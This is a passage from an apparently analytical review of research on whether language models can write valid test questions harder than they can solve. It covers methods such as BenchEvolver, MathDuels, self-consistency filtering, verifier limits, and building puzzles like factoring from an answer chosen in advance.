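But the review may have missed some ambiguous problems. In another of the paper's examples, a runner covers 60 meters a day on three days of a recovery week, 180 meters in all. The next week, he runs "double the distance he covered during his recovery week for each day". The answer key uses double the weekly total, 360 meters a day, and gives a final answer of 2,100. Gemini 1.5 Pro doubled the daily distance instead and answered 420. Patel and colleagues count this as the solver's mistake, but both readings are reasonable.

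CHASE produced harder questions than direct prompting. When the researchers showed GPT-4o some examples and asked for more document questions, it answered 78% of the new ones correctly, compared with 55.3% of those made with CHASE. They discarded the same proportion of solved questions in both cases. Of 100 arithmetic problems made by direct prompting, 34 had errors.

### Facts from a source document

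A document can give the author model facts that a solver must already know. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) is a later version of the work in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions that nearly every model could answer. The author model reads a section of a document, picks out topics, and writes a question and answer about each, but the solver sees only the question.

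Llama 3.3 70B was given a passage about the war between Britain and France in North America. It wrote a question about the year in which French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with four years as options. The passage gives the answer, 1757, but a copy of Llama without the passage would have to recall the year or guess.

For factual questions, the impossibility claim is easy to disprove. A model can read a document written after its training ended and ask about a detail that a copy without the document could not know. The question is valid and may be very hard, but only because the solver lacks a fact.

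A model that writes questions from a document can still write easy ones, as GPT-4.1-mini's set shows. Majurski and Matuszek found that longer questions tended to be easier, and suspect that the extra detail helps solvers recall the answer. They reviewed 120 questions that another model, gpt-oss-120b, had written from textbooks, and found 111 well formed and correctly answered. They don't report how well any model did on the questions it wrote, and they say the method can't yet test the most capable models.

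### Programs changed before the question

*BenchEvolver*, the system that alters a working program before writing the question, reports how well models solved the problems they wrote. Gemini 3 Flash solved 88.0% of the medium-difficulty problems it started from, but 67.1% of the new problems it made from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.5% of a set of hard problems, but 56.8% of its own versions of them. Each model had four attempts at every problem.

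One of the paper's examples gives a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbors as the original. Every such list comes from adding the same amount to every number in the original, so each range allows an unbroken run of starting values, and the solver only needs to count the values that all the runs share. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the new list can start at 1 or 2, so the answer is 2.

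The new version replaces differences with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. The permitted starting values may now have gaps. For example, if the starting value XOR 2 must be 1 or 2, only 0 and 3 work, which leaves a gap at 1 and 2. The solver can no longer just find where unbroken runs overlap, and has to count possibilities one binary digit at a time.

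Counting by binary digits is also a standard technique, so this problem fits Zhou and colleagues' description of recombination too. Programming experts reviewed a larger sample and found that in 95.6% of the groups they examined, the model's new problems needed at least one type of algorithm that the original didn't, though not necessarily one that was new to programming. Their median estimate of the Codeforces rating rose from 1,125 for the original problems to 2,100 for the new ones.

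Faulty problems can't account for much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop. In a related sample, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 96.7% of its accepted problems valid. If the same rate held here, faulty problems would account for at most about 3 percentage points of Gemini's 43% failure rate. GPT-5.5, which played no part in selecting the problems, also fell from 97.1% to 62.3% on this set, so the problems were not hard for Gemini alone.

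The scores cover only the hardest problems the models wrote, because the system kept a problem only if a panel of solvers did worse on it than on the original. Each of the two Gemini models was on the panel for its own problems.

In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-20b wrote new problems and was the only model to attempt them. It started from problems it had solved in all five attempts, and the system kept a new problem only if the model did worse on it but still solved it at least once. This rule yielded 586 problems. It helps exclude broken problems, but it also removes every valid problem the model never solved, which would include those furthest above its ability.

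### A record of past mistakes

In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) gave the model writing the problems much less help. Llama 3.3 70B attempted each problem in the MATH benchmark five times. GPT-4.1-mini then looked for patterns in the problems that Llama had failed every time and proposed topics on which Llama was weak. Llama wrote new problems on these topics, starting from only a description of where it tended to go wrong, without a document or worked solution.

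DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand and removed flawed problems. The answer keys therefore didn't depend on Llama's own solutions, which avoids the usual difficulty that an author who can't solve a problem also can't write its key.

Fu and colleagues tested ten topics with 20 problems each. Llama solved only 45% of the problems on modular arithmetic, divisibility and properties of integers, and 55% of those on evaluating functions and basic transformations. It solved 90% or more of the problems on six other topics. It averaged 78.5% over all ten, almost the same as its 77% on MATH, the benchmark it started from. Telling the model about its weaknesses therefore produced some hard sets, but the problems as a whole were no harder for it than MATH.

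The 45% figure comes from only 20 problems and has a standard error of about 11 points, so it doesn't establish that the average problem on that topic was above Llama's ability. But Llama failed 11 of those 20 problems, and 43 of all 200, after the researchers had removed the flawed ones. Fu and colleagues also noticed that Llama wrote more flawed problems on its weakest topics, so the valid problems it failed must make up less than 43 in 200 of everything it wrote.

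### Possible, but perhaps still rare

Language models can write valid test items that they cannot solve. BenchEvolver is the best evidence among these cases, because its answer keys came from running programs, the models had several attempts at their own problems, and other models could solve many of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been able to solve some of its problems despite failing them a few times, but it failed 43% of all its attempts, which is too many for broken problems and occasional mistakes to explain.

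The claim could be narrowed to authors that write the question first and take the answer key from their own solution. AutoCode is the closest test of this narrower claim, since its author changed the problem and then wrote the reference solution. For 5% of the problems, the model succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, which counts against even the narrower claim.

The claim that models rarely write valid items they cannot solve is harder to test, because none of these studies measured how often this happens when a model writes without help. In AutoCode, the rate was at most about 9%, but the model had an existing problem to alter. In CHASE, GPT-4o-mini failed an estimated 11–21% of its own arithmetic problems before the researchers selected the hard ones, but it had built the problems up over several rounds, and some were faulty. In the Token Games, models failed 10% of their own valid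 puzzles, but some chose puzzles that are much easier to write than to solve. A model without such advantages would probably write items beyond its ability less often. If one in ten counts as rare, the claim is therefore still tenable for models writing unaided.

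## Explanations from how writing relates to solving

Language models can write valid items above their own ability, but most of the items they write are well below it. This may be because they mostly draft easy items, or because later checks remove the hard ones. The two explanations predict different effects from better answer keys, better verifiers and stronger author models, so the findings so far can help test them.

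### Selection by the author's own solution

Test builders often have the model that wrote an item solve it more than once, and keep the item only if the answers agree. This favors items the model finds easy, even if it also wrote hard ones.

Suppose an author solves an item with chance p, its attempts are independent, and its wrong answers never coincide. Two solutions then agree only if both are right, so the item survives with chance p². An item the author solves 90% of the time survives with chance 0.81, and one it solves 30% of the time survives with chance 0.09, so the easier item is 9 times as likely to survive. If three solutions must agree, the chances are 0.729 and 0.027, and the easier item is 27 times as likely to survive.

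The table shows what happens if an author writes equal numbers of these two kinds of item.

| Correct solutions required | Share of hard items among survivors | Author's average solve rate on survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 25% | 75% |
| Two | 10% | 84% |
| Three | 3.6% | 88% |

In practice, wrong answers coincide. Suppose 30% of attempts at a hard item are right and half make the same mistake. Two solutions then agree on the right answer with chance 0.09 and on the wrong one with chance 0.25, so if items are kept only when both solutions agree, about 74% of the hard items kept have the wrong answer in the key. Requiring three matching solutions raises this to 82%. The stricter rule keeps fewer hard items, and a larger share of them have a wrong key.

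*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured a similar effect by comparing single answers with majority votes over 64 answers. For small models, voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

The selection explanation predicts that a filter based on correct solutions will make a set easier even if the model didn't write the original problems. *DART-Math* (2024) found this in MetaMathQA, a training set built by having a model solve problems derived from the MATH benchmark and keeping only correct solutions. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but the finished set shifted towards easier ones. The shift was smaller for grade-school problems, most of which the model could solve.

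But selection can't explain why items are easy even without such a filter. In MathDuels, the verifier replaced wrong keys and excluded only 2% of the problems, yet the problems were still far below the ability of the models that wrote them. In ASK-E, at most 1% of sessions failed the agreement check, and most of the questions written without trial rounds were too easy. Selection makes some model-written sets easier, but most of the drafts are easy to begin with.

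A test builder can also remove this kind of selection by getting the answer key from something other than the model that writes the items. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) does this for mixed-integer linear programs, which ask for the best values of several quantities, some of them whole numbers, within linear limits. The model proposes problems, and a conventional optimization program checks that each has a solution, proves which solution is best and records how much searching this took. The model earns more reward when the program has to search more, so it can be rewarded for a problem it could never solve itself.

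Sayeedi and colleagues used another way to avoid relying on the writing model's own solution, which was to rewrite problems whose answers they already knew. Their checks also stopped the model from making a problem harder by breaking it, for example by dropping a rule for settling ties.

### Whether an author can always solve an item it has keyed

The selection calculation gives some support to Patel and colleagues' argument that a model can always solve a problem it has written and keyed itself. If an author's chances of solving its items have mean m and variance v, keeping only the items it solves on one attempt raises the mean to m + v/m. In the example above, the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.09/0.60 = 0.75. An item with a correct key is therefore more likely than an average draft to be within its author's competence.

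But the argument doesn't hold for every item. A single correct solution may be luck, and a model may have the answer only because it started with the answer and built the question around it.

The Token Games shows that models can usually, but not always, solve the puzzles they write. Every valid puzzle had a correct sample solution, but a fresh copy of the model that wrote it still failed 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini failed 20% of its own puzzles.

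The same contest limits how much selection could have inflated the solve rate. If the fresh copies had failed every puzzle that Henniger and Poesia excluded for a wrong sample solution, they would still have solved 8,296 of all 12,852 puzzles, or 65%. The average claim therefore holds across all models even in this worst case. It may not hold for individual models, because the same calculation gives 35% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23% for GPT-4o. Their true rates on valid puzzles are probably higher, since some of the excluded puzzles may have had no solution.

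### Familiar types of problem

Language models learn mostly from human-written text. Common exercises appear in it many times, usually with worked solutions. When asked for a hard problem, a model may therefore reproduce a familiar type that it learned to solve from the same text.

If this is right, easy items should look like textbook exercises, and a good solver may still be a poor author. Many of the problems in MathDuels are easy in this way. For example, MiniMax M2.7 wrote a problem about whether a function that jumps from 1 to 0 is continuous at the jump when the number line has the "lower limit topology". This is a standard textbook example whose answer follows directly from the definition, and every solver got it right.

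Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a problem asking for the probability that the first king in a shuffled deck comes before the second queen, given that it comes before the first jack. Only the twelve kings, queens and jacks matter. Both conditions hold if the first of these cards is a king, or if the first is a queen and the second a king. The chance of this is 4/12 + (4/12 × 4/11) = 5/11. The first king comes before the first jack half the time, so the answer is (5/11)/(1/2) = 10/11. Every solver got this right too.

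Solvers averaged 92.2% on probability and statistics, the highest score of the six fields, and 82.5% on discrete mathematics, the lowest. Xu and colleagues don't think this gap reflects how hard the fields are. They found that many of the probability problems reduced to familiar patterns, such as conditioning on an event or using symmetry.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) most directly asked models for items above their own ability. Each model had to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail, give the correct answer and explain why it might get it wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France and suggested that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one about which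 of several "berries" is not botanically a berry. All three answered their own questions correctly.

The last two questions are well known for misleading people. The models seem to have reproduced what people describe as difficult, which is weak evidence of what is difficult for a model.

Other comparisons also show strong solvers writing easy items. Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models answered questions and how well they designed benchmarks. In *League of LLMs* (2025), eight models set programming tasks for one another. OpenAI's o3-mini did well on the others' tasks, but its own were among the easiest.

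The variety of puzzles in the Token Games seems to count against this explanation. Henniger and Poesia labeled the puzzles with 3,607 topics, 81% of which appeared in five puzzles or fewer. But each puzzle had more than five labels on average, so an unusual puzzle could still combine familiar parts. Familiarity also makes an item easy only if models can solve the usual version of that type. Programmers know hashing well, yet most opponents failed to solve GPT-5.4's hashing puzzles.

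The evidence is still indirect. A proper test would measure how often each type of problem appears in a model's training data, then check whether the model writes and solves the common types more often. Still, a better writing procedure clearly helps, since the extra writing stages in MathDuels made the problems much harder without any change to the models writing them.

### Misjudged difficulty

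A model may also write easy items because it can't tell which of its ideas are hard. If so, its items should come closer to the intended difficulty when it sees how solvers perform, as happened in the trial rounds of ASK-E.

Models have trouble predicting their own failures. Ezra and colleagues gave 15 models groups of four questions with the answers, and asked each model to rank the questions by how difficult it would find them. The true ranking put the questions the model answered correctly first, ordered from fewest tokens used to most. Larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models did no better than the others, averaging 68.3% against 68.7%.

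Li and colleagues compared models' difficulty ratings with the models' own mistakes. They calculated the chance that a model gives a higher rating to a question it fails than to one it answers correctly. The average was 0.56 across 21 models, and GPT-5 scored 0.67, where 0.5 means no relation. However, the models were rating difficulty for students, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well they judge their own limits.

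A model with no bias in judging difficulty can still write mostly easy items if it can solve most of what it thinks of. This is a reply to the objection that poor judgment should make items too hard as often as too easy, or more often if models underrate difficulty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author can solve 90% of the items it might write. It drafts two, and submits the one it thinks is harder. Let A be the chance that it picks correctly when it can solve one draft and not the other. The chance that it submits an item it can't solve is

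0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × A = 0.01 + 0.18A

With A at 0.5, this is 10%, the same as choosing at random. It rises to 11% with A at 0.56 and to 13% with A at 0.67. Even perfect judgment gives just 19%, because most pairs contain no hard item. Better judgment therefore helps only if the author produces enough hard drafts to choose from.

A language model that aims to write questions humans find hard could judge difficulty for students perfectly and still write questions that models find easy. Li and colleagues looked at the third of the medical licensing questions that students found hardest. For 70.4% of these questions, more than 90% of the models answered correctly.

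Measuring the results can correct much of this. In *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025), models chose a task's settings, such as its size, then adjusted them based on measured performance to reach a target difficulty. Over ten rounds, they got closer to the target faster than a competing search method did. On a simulated airline customer-service task, Claude Opus 4.1 ended within 7.7 percentage points of the target on average. This method needs a task with adjustable settings, so it doesn't directly apply to a question written from scratch.

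*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that a model that answers nearly everything correctly gives too little information to tell easy items from hard ones. A model that tests its own draft items has the same problem, since it may have to attempt each one many times before it fails any.

### A verifier no stronger than the author

A verifier that tries to solve each item may reject a valid one as broken because it is too hard for the verifier to solve. If so, it should reject the hardest valid items most often. *FLAMES* (2025) tested this by running a model-based solvability filter on 500 human-written problems from the MATH benchmark, all with known answers.

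| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 49% |

The filter rejected 30% of the problems overall and nearly half of the hardest, which reduced the share of level-5 problems from 27% to 19%. People wrote these problems, so the loss had nothing to do with how models write. Experts in Peng and colleagues' study found the same kind of loss among model-written questions.

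Developers of training data often accept this loss. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) first kept only problems that a small model failed in all four attempts, then dropped those that a stronger model couldn't solve. The second step cut the set from 815,300 problems to 459,600. The paper describes the discarded problems as too difficult or ambiguous, but the filter doesn't separate difficult problems from ambiguous ones.

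*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes a similar filter. It drops problems that a model never solves in 16 attempts, and problems where most attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key. The second rule removes problems with wrong keys, but it would also remove a correctly keyed problem if most attempts made the same mistake.

A verifier can sometimes check an item without solving it. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that verification is easier with a correct reference answer, because the verifier can compare against that answer instead of searching for it. A model that can't solve a hard competition problem may still be able to tell whether a reworded version is equivalent. However, this helps only if the reference answer is right, which is often in doubt when the item's author wrote it.

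The advantage also depends on the task. Many systems for mathematics and code rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found the same advantage for factual questions, but only when the model's exposure to the facts during training fell within a certain range.

Models may also check by solving, even when they could compare. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) added trivial errors to the reasoning in solutions to math problems but kept the correct final answers. Reasoning models that could solve such problems often missed the errors. When the researchers changed the models' internal representation of the final answer, many verdicts flipped, which suggests that the models judged the reasoning partly by whether it reached the answer they expected. A verifier that works this way gives little protection against errors in an item it can't solve.

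A weak verifier can't be the main reason for the easy items in MathDuels, because its verifier rejected so few items. A verifier's limits matter most when it filters an author's attempts at hard items.

### Whether writing demands more than solving

Pratt and colleagues argue that writing a question that separates two solvers takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more. They accept that someone with no skill can write a question that is too hard for everyone. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When they wrote, people knew that proving it was beyond human ability without knowing what a proof would involve.

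According to one explanation, an author who wants a question to be too hard for one solver but not for another has to judge how hard it is, which requires understanding how to solve it. If so, an author could not reliably aim at a level above its own.

This predicts that better solvers will be better authors and that practice in writing will help with solving. The findings partly support both predictions. Better solvers tended to rank higher as authors in all four contests, and the small model that Pratt and colleagues trained to write questions became slightly better at answering them. But the rank correlation of 0.37 that Zheng and colleagues found and the easy tasks that o3-mini wrote suggest that the two skills are only partly the same.

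The argument also doesn't cover authors that measure difficulty by trial and error. Suppose an author can multiply numbers but can't factor large ones. It multiplies two small primes, asks both solvers to factor the product, and repeats this with longer primes until only one solver succeeds. The difficulty of that problem lies between the two solvers' abilities, and the author knows the answer because it chose the primes, even though it couldn't have factored the product.

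This works because factoring problems have an obvious way to adjust difficulty and the model writing them knows the answer from the start. Pratt and colleagues' argument is more convincing for problems without these advantages. A model writing a new question about group theory has no setting that gradually raises the difficulty, and it may have to solve the question to know whether its idea makes sense.

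### The generative AI paradox

Another line of research questions whether writing something well requires understanding it at all. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to do the same. They state the hypothesis in terms of performance at generating (g) and understanding (u). If a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person should understand it better by more than some margin ε:

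g(person) = g(model) implies u(person) − u(model) > ε

The researchers compared how well models and people could write an answer with how well they could pick the right one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing, and on 7 of them both models did. On one summarization task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were subtly wrong.

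The researchers also asked models about text the models had written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said only one design had been sketched.

The models West and colleagues tested are old. Their hypothesis requires only that a model be worse at understanding than a person who writes equally well, so the model doesn't have to be worse at understanding than at writing. *The Future of Facts* also notes that West and colleagues studied a different kind of task from factual recall, so the same mechanism need not apply to both.

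The paradox would predict the opposite of the main finding. If models often wrote expert-level questions that they didn't understand, their items should tend to be too hard for them, but fresh copies usually answer them correctly. The paradox better explains broken items, such as a fluent question with contradictory conditions or a valid problem with a carelessly written answer key. Xu and colleagues similarly take DeepSeek's problem about the Volterra operator as evidence that posing a coherent problem and carrying out the standard steps to solve it are separate abilities.

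### When constructing is easier than solving

Factoring the product of two primes is a simple example of a problem that is easier to write than to solve. An author can quickly multiply 1,009 by 1,013 and ask for the factors of 1,022,117, but a solver without a calculator has to try one prime after another. A computer can factor a number this small at once, but the gap in difficulty grows with the length of the primes. If each prime has 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can factor the product with existing computers.

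For the Token Games, GPT-5.4 wrote a factoring puzzle whose intended answer is 2¹²⁷ − 1, a 39-digit prime. Grok 4.20 failed to find it.

The same approach works for other problems if three conditions hold. The author must be able to choose the answer first and derive the question from it in an easy step. Reversing that step must take a long search or require information that the solver lacks. Checking the answer must take little work.

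Logic and scheduling problems often meet these conditions. *ASP-Bench* (2026) contains problems that solvers must turn into logical rules for a computer. A coding agent and human overseers first wrote 64 easy problems, then made harder versions. For many of the harder versions, they generated a solution and built the constraints around it. Similarly, one could fill in a timetable first and then write rules that it obeys. The author would know that at least one solution exists, while the solver might have to search a huge number of possible timetables.

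*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) uses programs to generate problems of this kind, which have no known efficient general method of solution. Each problem has at least one solution, and a program checks the solver's answer. The programs can generate larger problems as models improve, although the paper notes that size alone does not reliably indicate difficulty.

When a model writes questions from a document, its advantage over the solver is information. Majurski and Matuszek rely on this by showing the document only to the model that writes the questions. CHASE also hides some of the information the solver needs, while BenchEvolver runs a program to get its answers. A model has no such advantage when it asks how many groups of a certain order have a given property, because choosing the answer first wouldn't help it find a condition that matches that answer.

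Even when the method is available, a model has to carry out the easy step correctly. In the Token Games, DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. It could have chosen any number, calculated the remainder, and used that as the target. It gave 123,456 as its solution, but the fifth power of that number leaves a remainder of 995,348, so the solution would have been correct only if that had been the target.

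The contest excluded DeepSeek's puzzle, although it has a solution. The modulus is 1,009 × 1,013, and neither 1,008 nor 1,012 is divisible by 5. Taking fifth powers therefore only rearranges the possible remainders, so exactly one of them gives 754,241. A model able to run code could have supplied the correct solution.

A planted answer also doesn't guarantee a hard problem, because the problem may have another answer that is easier to find. DeepSeek wrote another puzzle whose intended solution required a fairly advanced argument about remainders, but GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked.

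### Why ordinary requests seldom use this advantage

When Ezra and colleagues asked models for questions they would fail, none of the models chose an answer first and built a question from it. The researchers suggest that a model could have hashed a four-word phrase and asked for the phrase's second word, or multiplied two primes and asked for a digit of each. No model raised the mistaken objection that it couldn't fail a question whose answer it had to supply.

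Many puzzle authors in the Token Games used cryptography. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved it, as did many of the hardest puzzles overall. In tests outside the duels, three models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles, compared with 94% of those about manipulating digits.

The models in the Token Games were mostly newer, which may account for part of the difference. But the task also made the method easier to find. Each puzzle was a program that could accept any working answer, and the writing models scored points only when their opponents failed. The writing models could also see which earlier puzzles had worked.

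An ordinary request for a difficult physics or reading question includes none of this and suggests a familiar exam question instead. Factoring a large number would be a poor test of either subject, and a model without code may also struggle to calculate a hash or multiply long numbers. The method is therefore rare in ordinary tests, partly because the request doesn't prompt models to use it and partly because it would often produce an unsuitable item.

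### Limits that rise with ability

Some of these explanations imply a limit on item difficulty that rises as the model improves. If an item is kept only when the model that wrote it or an equally strong verifier can solve it, a stronger model will keep harder items, but only ones within its competence. Computing the answers with a program removes this limit. A much stronger verifier also removes it, but none exists for the strongest models.

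If a model writes easy items because it repeats familiar problem types or misses the difficulty it intends, that doesn't imply that its solving ability limits how hard its items can be. Familiar problems can stay easy while the model gets better at solving, so the gap between its ability and the difficulty of its items may grow. Prompts that rule out the usual problem types, and trials with real solvers, can reduce that gap without making the model more capable.

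Pratt and colleagues' argument implies the most persistent limit. If an author has to understand a solution before it can place an item at the right difficulty, no change to the filter will let it reliably target difficulties above its own level. This limit applies only when the author can neither build the item around an answer chosen in advance nor measure the item's difficulty by testing it.

The MathDuels ratings offer a rough test of whether ability is the main limit on how hard a model's problems are. If it were, problem difficulty should rise about as fast as solving ability. The five strongest solvers rate 593 points higher on average than the five weakest, but their problems are only 263 points harder. Chance errors in the solver ratings exaggerate this difference somewhat, and the penalty on extreme difficulties also affects the figures. Even so, the result is easier to explain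 if the strongest authors are limited more by what they choose to write than by what they can solve.
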